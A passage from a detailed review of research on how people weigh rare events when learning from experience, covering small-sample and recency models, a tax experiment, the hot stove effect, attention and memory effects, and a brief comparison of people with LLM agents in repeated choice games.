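Samplers gave a rare good outcome about as much weight as its probability warranted, or slightly less, and a rare bad outcome far more. Both groups were pessimistic overall, and experience reduced the weight given to rare events, both good and bad.

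Cubitt and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different method. In all their groups with an accurate sample, people on the whole overweighted rare events. The clearest sign of a remaining gap was that people who had no table of the cards gave a 2.5% chance of winning less weight than readers did. There was no such difference for rare bad outcomes, where Hau and colleagues' samplers differed most from readers. Cubitt and colleagues tested nine probabilities in each of many comparisons, so a few isolated differences are weak evidence.

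Other studies disagree even about whether people underweight or overweight rare events. In Wulff and colleagues' review, 12 analyses found underweighting in decisions from experience and 14 found overweighting. Three more found overweighting that was weaker than in decisions from description, one found almost no distortion, and two were inconclusive. The count is weak evidence because two articles supplied eight of the 14 findings of overweighting, and two of the 12 findings of underweighting come from experiments in which every draw was a paid choice.

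Glöckner and colleagues (2016) present the strongest challenge to the usual picture. In three experiments they found that people overweighted rare events more from experience than from description. The parameters that Wulff and colleagues list for these experiments imply the following weights for a 10% chance of the better outcome:

| Experiment | Weight from description | Weight from experience |
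|---|---|---|
| 1 | .06 | .10 |
| 2 | .08 | .13 |
| 3 | .16 | .24 |

Aydogan and Gao connect this to the familiar finding that people who are unsure of the probabilities tend to treat them as more alike, giving more weight to small ones and less to large ones. This effect should be stronger when people sample without knowing whether they have seen everything than when they have drawn every ball. That could explain why Glöckner and colleagues found more overweighting from experience, while Aydogan and Gao found less.

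The method of analysis matters too. In data from the Technion tournament, Glöckner and colleagues found mild overweighting (γ = .91), while Markant and colleagues found clear underweighting (γ = 1.41). Markant and colleagues' curve also reflects the rare events that people never saw, and it uses a different formula.

Pooling people with different samples can also distort the result, as Aydogan and Gao show. Suppose everyone uses Tversky and Kahneman's curve and draws five times from a button with a rare prize. Half never see the prize and half see it once, so the prize appears in 10% of all draws. The first half give it a weight of 0, and the second half, who saw it in 20% of their draws, give it a weight of .26. The average weight is .13, but the curve gives a 10% chance a weight of .19. A researcher who looked only at the group average would conclude that experience had weakened the overweighting,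 even though nobody's curve had changed.

The type of problem also contributes to the disagreement. When Wulff and colleagues fitted prospect theory to the frequencies people had actually seen, choices between two risky options showed overweighting, much as in decisions from description. For choices between a safe and a risky option, the best-fitting weights were close to the frequencies themselves. Wulff and colleagues advise caution because most of the problems in their pool were not designed for estimating weights, but the result is consistent with the gap being largest in choices between a safe and a risky option. In these choices, people who read a description overweight the rare event, while people who have sampled it weight it roughly according to its frequency in their sample. That difference is enough to produce a gap even if nobody underweights what they have seen.

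## Repeated choices with feedback

The evidence of underweighting is clearer when every button press is a paid choice than when people sample freely and choose once. With full feedback, after 75 rounds a person has typically seen an event of probability .1 seven or eight times, whichever button they pressed. Almost no one will have missed it, yet people still choose as if it mattered less than its probability warrants.

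*Reliance on small samples and the value of taxing reckless behaviors* (Yakobi, Cohen and colleagues, 2020) compares the predictions of two models with choice rates from rounds 76 to 100 of earlier experiments in which people could take a gamble or a sure 0. In one model, people pick the option with the higher average payoff over all past rounds, while in the other they rely on only a few of those rounds.

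| Gamble | Expected value | Took the gamble | Predicted from all past rounds | Predicted from a few past rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 with .9, otherwise −10 | −0.1 | 59% | 40% | 62% |
| 10 with .1, otherwise −1 | +0.1 | 27% | 59% | 38% |
| 11 or −9, equally likely | +1 | 55% | 83% | 58% |
| 9 or −11, equally likely | −1 | 43% | 18% | 42% |

In the top two rows, people mostly accepted a gamble that loses money on average and refused one that makes money. In both cases they chose as if the rare 10-point outcome hardly counted.

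Feedback also changes choices when people have read the odds. Erev's *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems* describes an experiment in which people chose 25 times between a sure loss of 1 and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20. They read a description of both options and saw outcomes from the sixth round on. Before they saw any outcomes, 49% of choices went to the gamble. After five rounds of feedback, 65% did, so choices shifted towards the gamble within a few rounds. Erev calls this a reversal, although choices were almost evenly split at the start.

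### Recalling a few past outcomes

Small samples can explain people's choices even after they have seen the rare event many times, if they recall only a few past rounds when choosing. In the small-samples model, a person on each round recalls k past rounds at random and picks the option that did better in them.

Take the choice between losing 1 for sure and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20, and suppose the person recalls five rounds. The sure loss averages −1 in every recalled sample. The gamble's average depends on how many losses come to mind:

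| Losses among the five recalled rounds | Chance | Average of the gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77% | 0 | Gamble |
| 1 | 20% | −4 | Sure loss |
| 2 or more | 2% | −8 or worse | Sure loss |

So the person gambles in 77% of rounds (.95⁵), although both options cost 1 per round on average. In general, most recalled samples leave out an event of probability p as long as

k < log(.5) / log(1 − p),

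which for p = .05 means 13 rounds or fewer.

The same formula gives the probability that someone who stops sampling early misses a rare event, but the consequences differ. A person who never sees the loss cannot take it into account. In the small-samples model, the loss stays in memory but comes to mind only in some rounds, so the person switches back and forth between the options.

Recalling more rounds doesn't reduce the underweighting smoothly. At k = 19, the person gambles only if they recall no losses, which happens 38% of the time. At k = 21, a single loss averages out to −0.95 per round, slightly better than the sure −1, so the person also gambles after recalling one loss, and the share jumps to 72%. Real people presumably differ in how much they recall, which would smooth out such jumps. To account for this, the model in the table of choice rates gives each person their own k, with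 every whole number from 1 to 9 equally likely.

The model also accounts for the two gambles in that table with equally likely outcomes, which vary a lot but include no rare events. The gamble on 11 or −9 is worth 1 on average, but it looks worse than 0 in half of all samples of five rounds. People who rely on such samples will often choose the worse option, while someone who averages all past rounds will learn to choose the better one.

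Models built on this idea have done best in a series of open competitions to predict choices, but they are not always accurate. For the described choice between losing 1 and a chance of losing 20, the version with k from 1 to 9 predicts gambling in 78% of rounds, compared with the observed 65%. Even a model that correctly predicts how often people gamble may not describe how they decide.

### A tax that makes people more reckless

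Yakobi and colleagues' experiments led to a dispute over this. They studied rules that penalise a moderately reckless behaviour but not a more reckless one. In their second experiment, 161 people recruited online chose among three unmarked buttons for 100 rounds and saw all three outcomes each time. One button was safe. The other two usually gave more points but could cause an "accident", a loss of 20 points. A tax reduced the moderately risky button's payoff.

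| Button | Usual outcome | Chance of losing 20 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1.35 (0.6 in another group) | 0 | 1.35 (0.6) |
| Moderate risk, low tax | 1.6 | .03 | 0.95 |
| Moderate risk, high tax | 1.2 | .03 | 0.56 |
| High risk, never taxed | 1.5 | .06 | 0.21 |

The high tax makes the moderate risk less attractive, but it also pushes its usual outcome below the 1.5 of the high-risk button. The high-risk button then pays the most in 94% of rounds, although it is by far the worst choice on average. Someone who recalls five rounds will remember no accident from it 73% of the time. Someone who averages every round will usually learn to press the safe button. These were the choices in rounds 26 to 100:

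| Safe button pays | Tax | Safe | Moderate risk | High risk | Accidents per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Low | 28% | 62% | 10% | 2.5% |
| 0.6 | High | 30% | 21% | 49% | 3.6% |
| 1.35 | Low | 42% | 54% | 4% | 1.9% |
| 1.35 | High | 56% | 11% | 33% | 2.3% |

The high tax led people to avoid the moderate risk, but many of them switched to the high risk, and accidents rose. Even when the safe button paid 1.35 every time, people chose a button worth 0.21 a third of the time.

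An earlier experiment with 85 people included a condition without a tax. Accidents fell from 1.9% of rounds with no tax to 1.4% with the low tax, then rose to 1.8% with the high one. Yakobi and colleagues had predicted that the high tax would be worse than no tax, but it wasn't. A model that used all past rounds predicted the choices in that experiment somewhat better overall than the small-samples models, though it did not predict the rise in accidents.

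Yakobi and colleagues later fitted the models to both experiments, and in the best versions people recalled 13 to 24 rounds on average. That is well above five and barely counts as a small sample. It can still produce underweighting, because an average of 24 includes people who recall only a few rounds. The researchers calculated that people who draw with replacement underweight an event of probability .1 as long as the average number of rounds recalled stays below about 35.

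### Random recall or recent outcomes

Spektor and Wulff (2021), in *Myopia drives reckless behavior in response to over-taxation*, reanalysed the same data with a different mechanism. In their model, people recall no past rounds at all. They keep one running value Q for each button and adjust it after every outcome R:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × R.

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, determines how much the latest outcome counts. Each adjustment shrinks the influence of earlier outcomes, so recent outcomes count for more than old ones.

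This produces underweighting too. Suppose α is .16, the value that fitted the overall choice rates best, and consider again the choice between a sure loss of 1 and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20. After a long run without a loss, the gamble's value is close to 0. A loss lowers it to .16 × −20 = −3.2, so the person switches to the sure loss. Each harmless outcome then brings the value 16% closer to 0. After seven of them it is −0.94, and the gamble looks better again. Someone who decides this way gambles in roughly two thirds of rounds. With α = .9, they would return to the gamble after two harmless outcomes.

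Spektor and Wulff then estimated a learning rate for each person and found two groups. For 64% of people, α was .15 or lower, so even distant outcomes still influenced their choices somewhat. For 32%, whom Spektor and Wulff call myopic, it was .85 or higher, so they relied almost entirely on the last round or two. Right after an accident, the odds that a myopic person would choose the safe button were 2.6 times as high as usual, but the effect was gone one round later. Under the two taxes, myopic people had 3.1 accidents on average and the others had 1.8. The high tax added 0.8 accidents for myopic people and 0.36 for the rest. If this is right, reminding myopic people of their recent accidents might work nearly as well as a carefully set tax on everyone.

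Three of the four original researchers replied in *On the descriptive value of the reliance on small-samples assumption* (Erev, Cohen and Yakobi, 2022). They pointed out that the two sides had used different rules for turning values into choices. The reanalysis assumed that people sometimes press a button at random, while the original small-samples models did not. Erev and colleagues gave both models the same random element, fitted them to each person's choices at some tax levels, and used the results to predict that person's choices at another level. Random recall predicted better for 157 of 246 people (64%).

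To check how strongly people reacted to the last round, they also measured how much more often people chose an option after it had given the best outcome than after other rounds. The median difference was 16 percentage points. The random-recall model predicted about that much, while the running-value model predicted 41 points. The people whom Spektor and Wulff had classed as myopic did not form a separate cluster on this measure.

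This is evidence against the idea that a third of people forget everything but the last round or two, but much weaker evidence that people recall rounds at random. The scores Erev and colleagues report imply that their model gave people's actual choices a typical probability of about 41%, compared with 36% for the running-value model and 33% for blind guessing among three buttons. Neither model includes people's habit of pressing the same button again. In the second experiment, always predicting a repeat would have been right in 78% to 83% of rounds.

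### Searching for similar situations

People's choices in the rounds after a rare event are stronger evidence against a simple preference for recent outcomes. In *Reliance on small samples, the wavy recency effect, and similarity-based learning* (2015), Plonsky, Teodorescu and Erev report that, in published data, the influence of a rare event falls for the first few rounds, rises for a dozen or so, and then falls again. They call this the wavy recency effect. If recent outcomes counted most, the influence would be greatest in the next round and decline steadily afterwards.

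Erev summarizes typical results from choices between a sure 0 and a gamble with a rare, extreme outcome. Three rounds after the rare outcome occurred, people were least likely to make the choice that would be best if it occurred again. They were most likely to make that choice 11 to 16 rounds after. For example, people who see a rare win of 10 are least inclined to gamble three rounds later, then become more inclined, as if another win were due.

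The proposed explanation is that people look for patterns. They consider what happened the last few times they were in a similar situation, and judge similarity partly by the most recent sequence of outcomes. Erev illustrates this with two buttons. One always gives 0. The other has given −1, −1, −1, +2 three times in a row, followed by another −1, −1, −1. The second button has averaged −0.4 over the 15 rounds, but most readers will want to press it in the 16th. They base that choice on only the three earlier rounds that followed three losses, and ignore the other twelve.

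In this account, people use small samples because few past situations resemble the present one. They may remember a great deal more. Erev works this out for round 64 of a game in which a gamble gives 1 with probability .9 and otherwise −10, for a person who matches the last three outcomes:

| Last three outcomes of the gamble | Similar past rounds | Chance that the gamble looks better than 0 |
|---|---|---|
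| 1, 1, 1 | 44 | 50% |
| One −10 and two 1s | about 5 | 59% to 60% |

Right after a loss, the person has few similar rounds to go by, and most of those were followed by a win, so this is when they underweight the loss most. Once more than three rounds have passed, they have far more experience to draw on, and the underweighting disappears.

The calculation explains the dip but not the whole wave, because matching three outcomes doesn't explain why the loss keeps gaining influence until the 11th round or later. Plonsky, Teodorescu and Erev acknowledge that the real pattern is wavier than such rules predict, and they add the assumption that people sometimes follow trends instead. The rule also produces too little underweighting overall. When the rows of the table are weighted by how often they occur, it predicts gambling in about 52% of rounds, but people facing this gamble took it 59% of the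 time. Longer sequences would leave fewer matches. Hochman and Erev (2013), in *The partial-reinforcement extinction effect and the contingent-sampling hypothesis*, got the best fit to a related learning task with sequences of four.

Searching for patterns is pointless when the computer draws every outcome independently, as in these experiments, though it can pay off when conditions change.

Little can be inferred from an average choice rate about the process behind it, as a comparison between people and language models illustrates. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (Horowitz and Plonsky, 2025) compared 110 people with agents based on GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, two small models from 2024, in the same 100-round games with full feedback. In the game just described, people gambled in 71% of rounds and the agents in 74% to 90%, depending on the model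 and on how it received the history. When the rare outcome was a win, people gambled in 28% of rounds and the agents in 14% to 49%. Both people and agents therefore appeared to underweight rare events.

The agents and people behaved very differently from round to round. The agents reacted strongly to a rare outcome in the next round and had almost stopped reacting by the round after. Across four games, 78% to 91% of their choices went to the option that had done better in the previous round, compared with 67% of people's choices. Every prompt gave the agents the full list of past outcomes, but they did not use it. People showed the wavy pattern and, unlike the agents, also tended to switch after a surprise. Among people who had just played safe, 58% of choices went to the gamble after it had produced a loss of 10, but only 48% after it had produced its usual gain. Simple recency thus describes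 these agents well and people poorly, though newer models may behave differently.

### How a bad outcome ends exploration

In all of these experiments, people saw what every button gave, so they kept learning about options they avoided. Outside the laboratory, people seldom find out how the restaurant they didn't visit would have been. When feedback is partial in this way, people learn nothing more about an option while they avoid it. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, or on a cold one either.

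The effect occurs because people correct overestimates more often than underestimates. If early good luck makes an option look better than it is, people keep choosing it, and further outcomes lower their estimate. If bad luck makes it look worse, they stop choosing it and don't see the outcomes that would raise their estimate.

Suppose a person with partial feedback chooses repeatedly between the same sure loss of 1 and 1-in-20 chance of losing 20. The person starts with the gamble, remembers every outcome, and switches to the sure loss as soon as the gamble's average falls below −1. If the first loss comes in round 5, the average is −20/5 = −4 and the person switches. A first loss in any of the first 19 rounds has the same effect, and the probability of this is 1 − .95¹⁹ = 62%. People who get through those rounds without a loss can still switch later if losses come close together. By round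 100, 82% have switched.

Most of those who left now believe the gamble is worse than it is, and will go on believing it. With full feedback, they would have kept seeing zeros from the gamble, and its average would have moved back towards the true −1. The 18% who are still gambling have averages of −1 or better, and their estimates will become more accurate as they continue.

People don't have to avoid an option completely for this to happen. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, shows that it is enough for them to sample it less. In his example, an option is worth 0 on average, and a person tries it twice. If the average of the two outcomes is positive, they try it ten more times, and otherwise only once more. Now compare two people who started equally far from the truth:

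| Average of the first two outcomes | Further outcomes | Expected final average |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 10 | 2/12 = 0.17 |
| −1 | 1 | −2/3 = −0.67 |

The ten further outcomes, worth 0 on average, nearly erase the good impression. A single further outcome leaves most of the bad one in place. Good and bad starts are equally likely here, so the errors don't cancel out. For normally distributed outcomes with standard deviation σ, Denrell derives the expected final average when a person takes k outcomes first, then h more after a positive start or l more after a negative one:

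−σ√k(h − l) / [√(2π)(k + l)(k + h)].

With k = 2, h = 10, l = 1 and σ = 1, the bias is −0.14, and 59% of people end up with an average below 0. The bias grows when outcomes are more variable and shrinks as people gather more outcomes overall.

Denrell proves that perfectly rational learners, who know how options vary in general and allow for how little they have seen, hold beliefs that are correct on average. But when a good first impression leads to more sampling and outcomes are normally distributed, more than half of them still end up with a belief below the average value of such options, while a smaller number have high estimates that balance these out. Denrell suggests that the same process makes bad product reviews persist, because poorly reviewed products get fewer buyers who could correct the reviews, and that it may explain why people underestimate how trustworthy others are.

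### When a rare bad event gains influence

Relying on small samples and avoiding options that have gone badly both reduce the influence of a rare good event. For example, suppose a button gives 10 points with probability .1 and −1 otherwise, and the alternative is a sure 0. The button's expected value is 0.1, but 90% of people lose a point on the first press. Anyone who chooses by the average outcome so far will then switch to the sure 0 and never find out about the 10.

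Relying on a few remembered rounds and seeing only the outcomes of one's own choices have opposite effects on how people respond to a rare bad event. People who recall only a few rounds will usually forget the loss and gamble, but people who see only the outcomes of their own choices may avoid the option after a single loss. A rare bad event therefore gains influence when people learn only about what they choose, are free to avoid the option, and experience a loss that is early or large enough to make the option's past outcomes look poor overall.

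A very rare event seldom meets the last condition. If the loss has a probability of 1 in 1,000, only about 10% of people will experience it in 100 rounds. Those people may avoid the option from then on, while the other 90% have no reason from their own experience to do so. The average choice will still look like underweighting, although it combines many people who ignore the event with a few who remain strongly influenced by it.

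Poor recall also weakens the hot stove effect. A person who has been avoiding a button but bases each choice on five recalled rounds will sometimes recall only harmless rounds, try the button again, and get new outcomes that correct the bad impression. This may be why Barron and Erev's 2003 study found underweighting of a rare bad outcome despite partial feedback.

A later analysis, *Learning in settings with partial feedback and the wavy recency effect* (Plonsky and Erev, 2017), provides more direct evidence that the two processes interact. Rare good outcomes produced the wavy pattern, and people were least likely to gamble two rounds after the win. Rare bad outcomes produced the pattern when people saw the outcomes of both buttons, but not under partial feedback, when they saw only the outcome of the button they chose. Plonsky and Erev attribute the difference to the hot stove effect, since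 people who avoid the gamble after a loss don't see the outcomes that would bring them back.

### The first outcome

If a bad outcome has the most effect when it comes early, the first outcome should matter most. Shteingart, Neiman and Loewenstein tested this in *The Role of First Impression in Operant Learning* (2013), using more than 200,000 choices by 200 students. The students chose 100 times between a safe and a risky button with about the same expected value, and saw only the outcome of the button they pressed. They chose the risky button in 31% of later rounds if it gave its lower outcome on the first try, and in 47% if it gave the higher one. The difference was still significant in round 100. The computer drew the first outcome at random, so more cautious people were no more likely to start with a bad one, and the outcome itself must have caused the difference.

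Shteingart and colleagues argue that this explains much of the underweighting of rare events. When one outcome has a probability of .1, 90% of people start with the other. If the averages of 31% after a bad first outcome and 47% after a good one applied to every problem, people would take the risk in 33% of rounds when the good outcome is rare and in 45% when the bad one is, with the difference due only to the first outcome.

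The hot stove effect alone did not explain why a first impression lasts so long in simulations by Shteingart and colleagues. They first simulated people who avoid options with poor outcomes and who adjust a running value by the same fraction after every outcome, including the first, but this did not reproduce the results. The simulation worked better when the first outcome replaced the starting value, which gives that outcome far more weight than any later one.

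A recent study found no such lasting effect when people had to keep trying every option. Ludvig, McMillan and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Initial Experiences on Risky Choice*, had 382 students choose between pairs of on-screen doors over six blocks of 80 rounds. In one of their two experiments, a risky door gave its better outcome 80% of the time in the first block for some students and 20% of the time for others. The chances were even in the second block, reversed in the third, and even again from then on. The students responded to the odds in the first block, but by the last two blocks the groups took about the same amount of risk. The other experiment, which varied how often the most extreme outcomes appeared, had the same result.

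The design may explain why these results differ from Shteingart and colleagues'. In half of the rounds, only one door appeared, and the student had to open it. A student who had come to dislike a risky door therefore still saw its outcomes ten times per block, which removes the main cause of the hot stove effect. Ludvig and colleagues suggest another reason, that the sudden reversal of the odds may have led students to treat what followed as a new situation.

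People seem to learn early what counts as a bad outcome and to keep that standard. In an experiment with 372 people, one pair of doors offered a sure 30 or an even chance of 20 or 40, and another offered a sure 70 or an even chance of 60 or 80. People took the risk 22 percentage points less often in the low pair than in the high pair, apparently because 20 was the worst outcome in the game and 80 the best. An additional door that paid 5 or 95 reduced this difference to 10 points if it was there from the start, but had no effect if it appeared only halfway through. The evidence is modest, since the overall difference among the three groups was not significant (p = .12) and the planned comparisons were significant only in one-sided tests.

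## Attention and memory for sampled outcomes

Researchers can record every outcome that appears on a person's screen, but an outcome can affect a choice only if the person notices it and remembers it when choosing. Olschewski and colleagues (2023), in *The future of decisions from experience*, treat attending to experiences and recalling them as separate processes.

Inattention can make a rare event count for less or for more, depending on which outcomes people miss. Suppose someone draws seven times from the button that gives 32 with probability .1 and otherwise 0, and fails to notice 30% of the outcomes at random. Each draw has a .07 chance of producing a 32 they notice, so the chance that they never notice one rises from 48% to 60% (.93⁷). If they notice every 32 and overlook only zeros, that chance stays at 48%, but 32s make up about 14% of the outcomes they notice on average, so a 32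 seems more common than it is.

### Attention to outcomes fades

Many models of repeated choice assume that people take in every outcome. Ashby and Rakow (2016), in *Eyes on the Prize*, tested this assumption in two eye-tracking studies. People chose repeatedly between two options and were shown the outcomes of both after each choice. They often did not look at the outcomes, and looked less as the choices went on. They looked more at the outcome of the option they had chosen than at that of the other option, and more when all outcomes were gains than when some or all were losses.

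Full feedback therefore puts the information on the screen but doesn't guarantee that people look at it. Someone who no longer checks the other option is in almost the same position as someone with partial feedback, and may keep a bad impression of that option for the same reason. Ashby and Rakow also found that people who looked more at the outcome they had passed up were more likely to switch to that option on the next choice. This link is correlational. Looking may have prompted the switch, but people already thinking of switching may also have been more curious about the other option.

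Fading attention could help explain why early outcomes have a lasting influence. In *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities*, people chose between an option that won 50% of the time and one whose win rate fell from 70% to 30% after 40 rounds. They quickly came to prefer the second option. After the change they shifted towards the first, but their preference was weaker, even though the better option led by 20 percentage points in both periods. The paper suggests that people may have been paying less attention by then. But someone who attended to every outcome and averaged them all would also adapt slowly, since it takes 40 rounds at 30% to bring an average of 70% down to 50%.

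### How uneven attention can look like probability weighting

People may also divide their attention unevenly between the options. In *Toward an attentional turn in research on risky choice*, Zilker and Pachur (2022) argue that this can produce choices that look like distorted probability weighting even when people process every probability correctly. In the attentional drift diffusion model they use, evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold, as in CHASE, but it builds up faster for an option while the person is attending to it.

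Zilker (2020), in *Measuring and Modeling the Construction of Preferences in Decision Making under Risk*, uses a version that is easy to work through. Apart from any general liking for safe or risky options, evidence for the safe option grows at a rate proportional to

(share of attention on safe × EV of safe) − (share of attention on risky × EV of risky).

Take the sure 3 and the 10% chance of 32, which has an expected value of 3.2:

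| Attention on the sure 3 | Rate of evidence for the sure 3 | Likely choice |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | .4 × 3 − .6 × 3.2 = −0.72 | Gamble |
| 50% | .5 × 3 − .5 × 3.2 = −0.10 | Gamble, by a small margin |
| 60% | .6 × 3 − .4 × 3.2 = +0.52 | Sure 3 |

With losses the effect reverses, because attending to a sure loss makes it look worse.

Now suppose a researcher sees only the choices and explains them with a weighting function. A person who gives 60% of their attention to the safe option will find a sure amount S and a probability p of winning x equally good when .6 × S = .4 × p × x, or S = .67 × p × x. If the researcher assumes that money is worth its face value, they will conclude that the person gives the probability a weight of S/x, which is .67p. In general, the apparent weight is p multiplied by the ratio of attention on the gamble to attention on the safe option:

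| Attention on the gamble | Apparent weight of a .10 chance of winning | Apparent weight of a .90 chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | .07 | .60 |
| 50% | .10 | .90 |
| 60% | .15 | 1 (the maximum) |

In the top row, the weight drops from 1 for a certain win to .60 for a nearly certain one. This happens only because the person attended more to the option that offers certainty, although it looks as if they overvalue certainty itself.

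In *Nonlinear Probability Weighting Can Reflect Attentional Biases in Sequential Sampling* (2021), Zilker and Pachur tested the idea by simulating choices with the full model, varying how attention was divided, and fitting prospect theory to the results. When attention favoured the safe option, the fitted weighting function was lower and more strongly curved than when it favoured the risky one. They found the same association in a large set of published data.

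Uneven attention also speeds up choices. In the example, the two options are worth almost the same, so evidence builds up very slowly when attention is equal. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *The Exploring Mind* describes a later analysis by Zilker in which uneven attention could raise the reward people earned per unit of time, even if it made their choices less accurate.

### Whether attention explains the description–experience gap

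*Is the description-experience gap a gap in attention?* (Zilker and Pachur, 2023) reports that people attend more to risky options, relative to safe ones, when they learn from experience than when they read descriptions. In both cases, people who attended more to the safe option chose it more often. The difference in attention statistically accounted for differences in choices and fitted weights.

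In the simple version above, though, more attention to the gamble makes people gamble more whether its rare outcome is good or bad. In the 2004 experiment, experience made people gamble more when the rare outcome was getting nothing, but less when it was winning 32. Attention could explain both changes only if it moved towards the gamble in one problem and towards the sure 3 in the other. That could happen if people lose interest in a button that has shown only zeros, but then the outcomes they sampled would be causing the shift in attention. Zilker and Pachur acknowledge that researchers know little about what causes uneven attention.

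Attention is also hard to separate from sampling error in the sampling paradigm. Zilker's analysis of decisions from experience measured attention by how people divided their draws between the options. Someone who makes 10 of 14 draws from the button with the 32 has a 35% chance of never seeing the prize, compared with 66% for someone who draws from it only four times. The first person has attended more to the gamble, but is also more likely to have seen the 32.

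Eye tracking avoids this problem when people choose between described gambles, since everyone has the same information. Zilker used it to compare younger and older adults. Both groups looked mostly at the safe option when its description was simple. This attention made safe gains more appealing and safe losses less appealing to younger adults, but made little difference to older adults. When both options were risky, people didn't consistently look at one more than the other, so attention barely affected the choice. The description–experience gap is also much smaller when both options are risky, which fits an explanation based on attention but doesn't confirm it.

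Some of the evidence that attention can change choices is causal, including several experiments cited by Zilker in which researchers manipulated people's attention and changed what they chose. The evidence that attention shapes probability weighting is mostly correlational. In *Prospect theory reflects selective allocation of attention* (2018), Pachur and colleagues recorded how long people inspected the outcomes and probabilities of described gambles. Those who spent less time on the probabilities had more strongly curved weighting functions, but they may have spent less time on them because they cared less about probabilities to begin with. *Attribute attention and option attention in risky choice* adds that attention to probabilities and attention to a particular option are at best weakly related and affect the fitted curve separately, so different patterns of attention can produce the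 same curve.

### Memory for the best and worst outcomes

Memory can increase the influence of some outcomes even when none of them is rare. In *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins*, Ludvig and Spetch (2011) had students choose between coloured doors. One door always gave 20 points, and another gave 0 or 40 with equal probability. Two more doors had the same amounts as losses. The students also chose between written versions of these options, without seeing the results.

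People who read descriptions of such options usually avoid risk with gains and gamble with losses. The 56 students in the analysis did this with the written versions, but with the doors they gambled more for gains than for losses. Sampling error can't explain the reversal, because the risky doors gave their better outcome 51.6% of the time for gains and 50.3% for losses.

Choosing a door brought an immediate win or loss, which might have put the students in a more excitable state. So in a second experiment, 27 students learned about the doors first and then made all their choices, both described and experienced, without feedback. They again gambled more for gains than for losses when choosing doors. Because the same people made both kinds of choice, a general taste for risk can't explain the difference, but neither experiment tested what caused it.

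Ludvig and Spetch suggested that people value amounts differently when they learn them from experience. Their later work with Christopher Madan gave another explanation, that people remember the best and worst outcomes in a setting too well. In this game, the best outcome was winning 40 and the worst was losing 40. If each comes to mind 60% of the time instead of 50%, the risky gain seems worth 24 instead of 20 and the risky loss seems like a loss of 24 instead of 20, so people should gamble for gains and avoid gambling with losses. People who remember an extreme outcome better also choose accordingly, but this evidence is correlational. The 2026 experiment provides some causal evidence, because adding a door that paid 5 or 95 changed which outcomes were extreme and modestly changed how much risk people took with the other doors.

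This explanation is less informative about the usual choice between a gamble and a sure amount. In the game with the four doors, an outcome of 0 was in the middle of the range. In a choice between a sure 3 and a 10% chance of 32, 0 is the worst outcome and 32 is the best, so people should remember both too well. Knowing that both are extreme isn't enough to work out which gets the larger boost in memory.

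How well people seem to remember outcomes also depends on how they are asked. Nie, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Representation Differences between Decisions from Description and Decisions from Experience*, gave 60 students problems with a rare win. Half read the probabilities, and half drew eight or ten times from each option and saw the rare win at exactly its true rate. The samplers estimated the win's frequency more accurately than its percentage, while the readers were almost perfect at both. People who have sampled may therefore remember a count and make mistakes when they convert it to a percentage. The task was easy, however, because a win with probability .2 appeared only twice in ten draws.

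### Rare rewards in mice and people

In most experiments, the rare outcome is also unusually large or small. *Posterior parietal cortex mediates rarity-induced decision bias* (Sheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) separated rarity from size by making every reward the same. Seventeen people each heard one of four sounds on every trial and pressed a left or right button. After a duck's call, for example, the left button paid off 80% of the time and the right button 20%. A reward for pressing the right button after that call was therefore rare, but it was the same as any other reward.

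Early in learning, people were more likely to repeat a choice the next time they heard the same sound if that choice had earned a rare reward than if it had earned a common one. This made their choices worse, since a rare reward comes from the button that usually gives no reward. A simulated learner that made the best use of the evidence was more likely to repeat a choice after a common reward. Rare missed rewards had no such effect on people.

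Sheng and colleagues trained mice on a similar task with two tones, in which the mice earned water or had to wait through a three-second timeout. Separate groups had rare outcomes at probabilities of .2 (nine mice), .1 (ten) and .05 (five). The rarer the reward, the larger its effect on later choices relative to that of a common reward. Rare timeouts also had a greater effect than common ones at .1 and .05, but the difference at .2 was not significant.

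The difference seems to come from how long the effect lasts. At reward probabilities of .2 and .1, rare and common rewards had about the same effect if the same tone came again immediately. When other trials came in between, the effect of a common reward faded quickly, while that of a rare one persisted or grew. The estimates for particular delays are rough in the rarest condition, because a mouse that chooses the wrong side in 40% of 500 trials gets only about ten rewards there when the reward probability is .05.

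These results are partly causal, because the experimenters set how rare the outcomes were and used light to switch off the posterior parietal cortex, a brain region involved in decisions. They found that this region drives the bias in mice that are still learning. Switching it off while the mouse received the outcome made no difference, so the activity that matters must come earlier in the trial, as the mouse heard the tone and chose. The comparison of rare with common rewards is weaker causal evidence, because a reward is rare only if the animal chose the worse side, and animals that choose a side for their own reasons may also be more likely to repeat it.

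Each rare reward thus had more influence than a common one, which is the opposite of underweighting. But at .2, a mouse that tries both sides equally is four times as likely to get a common reward as a rare one, so the common rewards can still have more total influence. All nine mice in that group eventually learned to choose the better side.

### Is it efficient to recall extreme outcomes?

Falk Lieder, Thomas Griffiths and Ming Hsu argue that thinking of extreme outcomes more often than they occur can be a sensible use of limited time. Someone who judges a gamble by imagining a few outcomes, in proportion to how often they occur, will usually leave out a rare one. They could instead use what statisticians call importance sampling, imagining extreme outcomes more often and giving each imagined instance less weight to compensate.

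Nobandegani, da Silva Castanheira and colleagues (2018), in *Over-representation of Extreme Events in Decision-Making*, give Lieder and colleagues' formula for how often an outcome o should come to mind:

q(o) ∝ p(o) × |u(o) − E(u)|.

Here p(o) is the outcome's probability, u(o) is its value to the person, and E(u) is the average value. For the 10% chance of 32, the average is 3.2 if the person values money at its amount. The formula gives .1 × 28.8 = 2.88 for the 32 and .9 × 3.2 = 2.88 for the 0, so each should come to mind half the time. To correct for the mismatch with the actual probabilities, the person weights each thought of a 32 by .1/.5 = 0.2 and each thought of a 0 by .9/.5 = 1.8, then takes the weighted average.

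With two thoughts, one of each outcome, the estimate is exactly right: (0.2 × 32 + 1.8 × 0)/2 = 3.2. But a quarter of the time both thoughts are of the 32, and the estimate is 32, because no zero is there to balance it. The correction works only if both outcomes come to mind:

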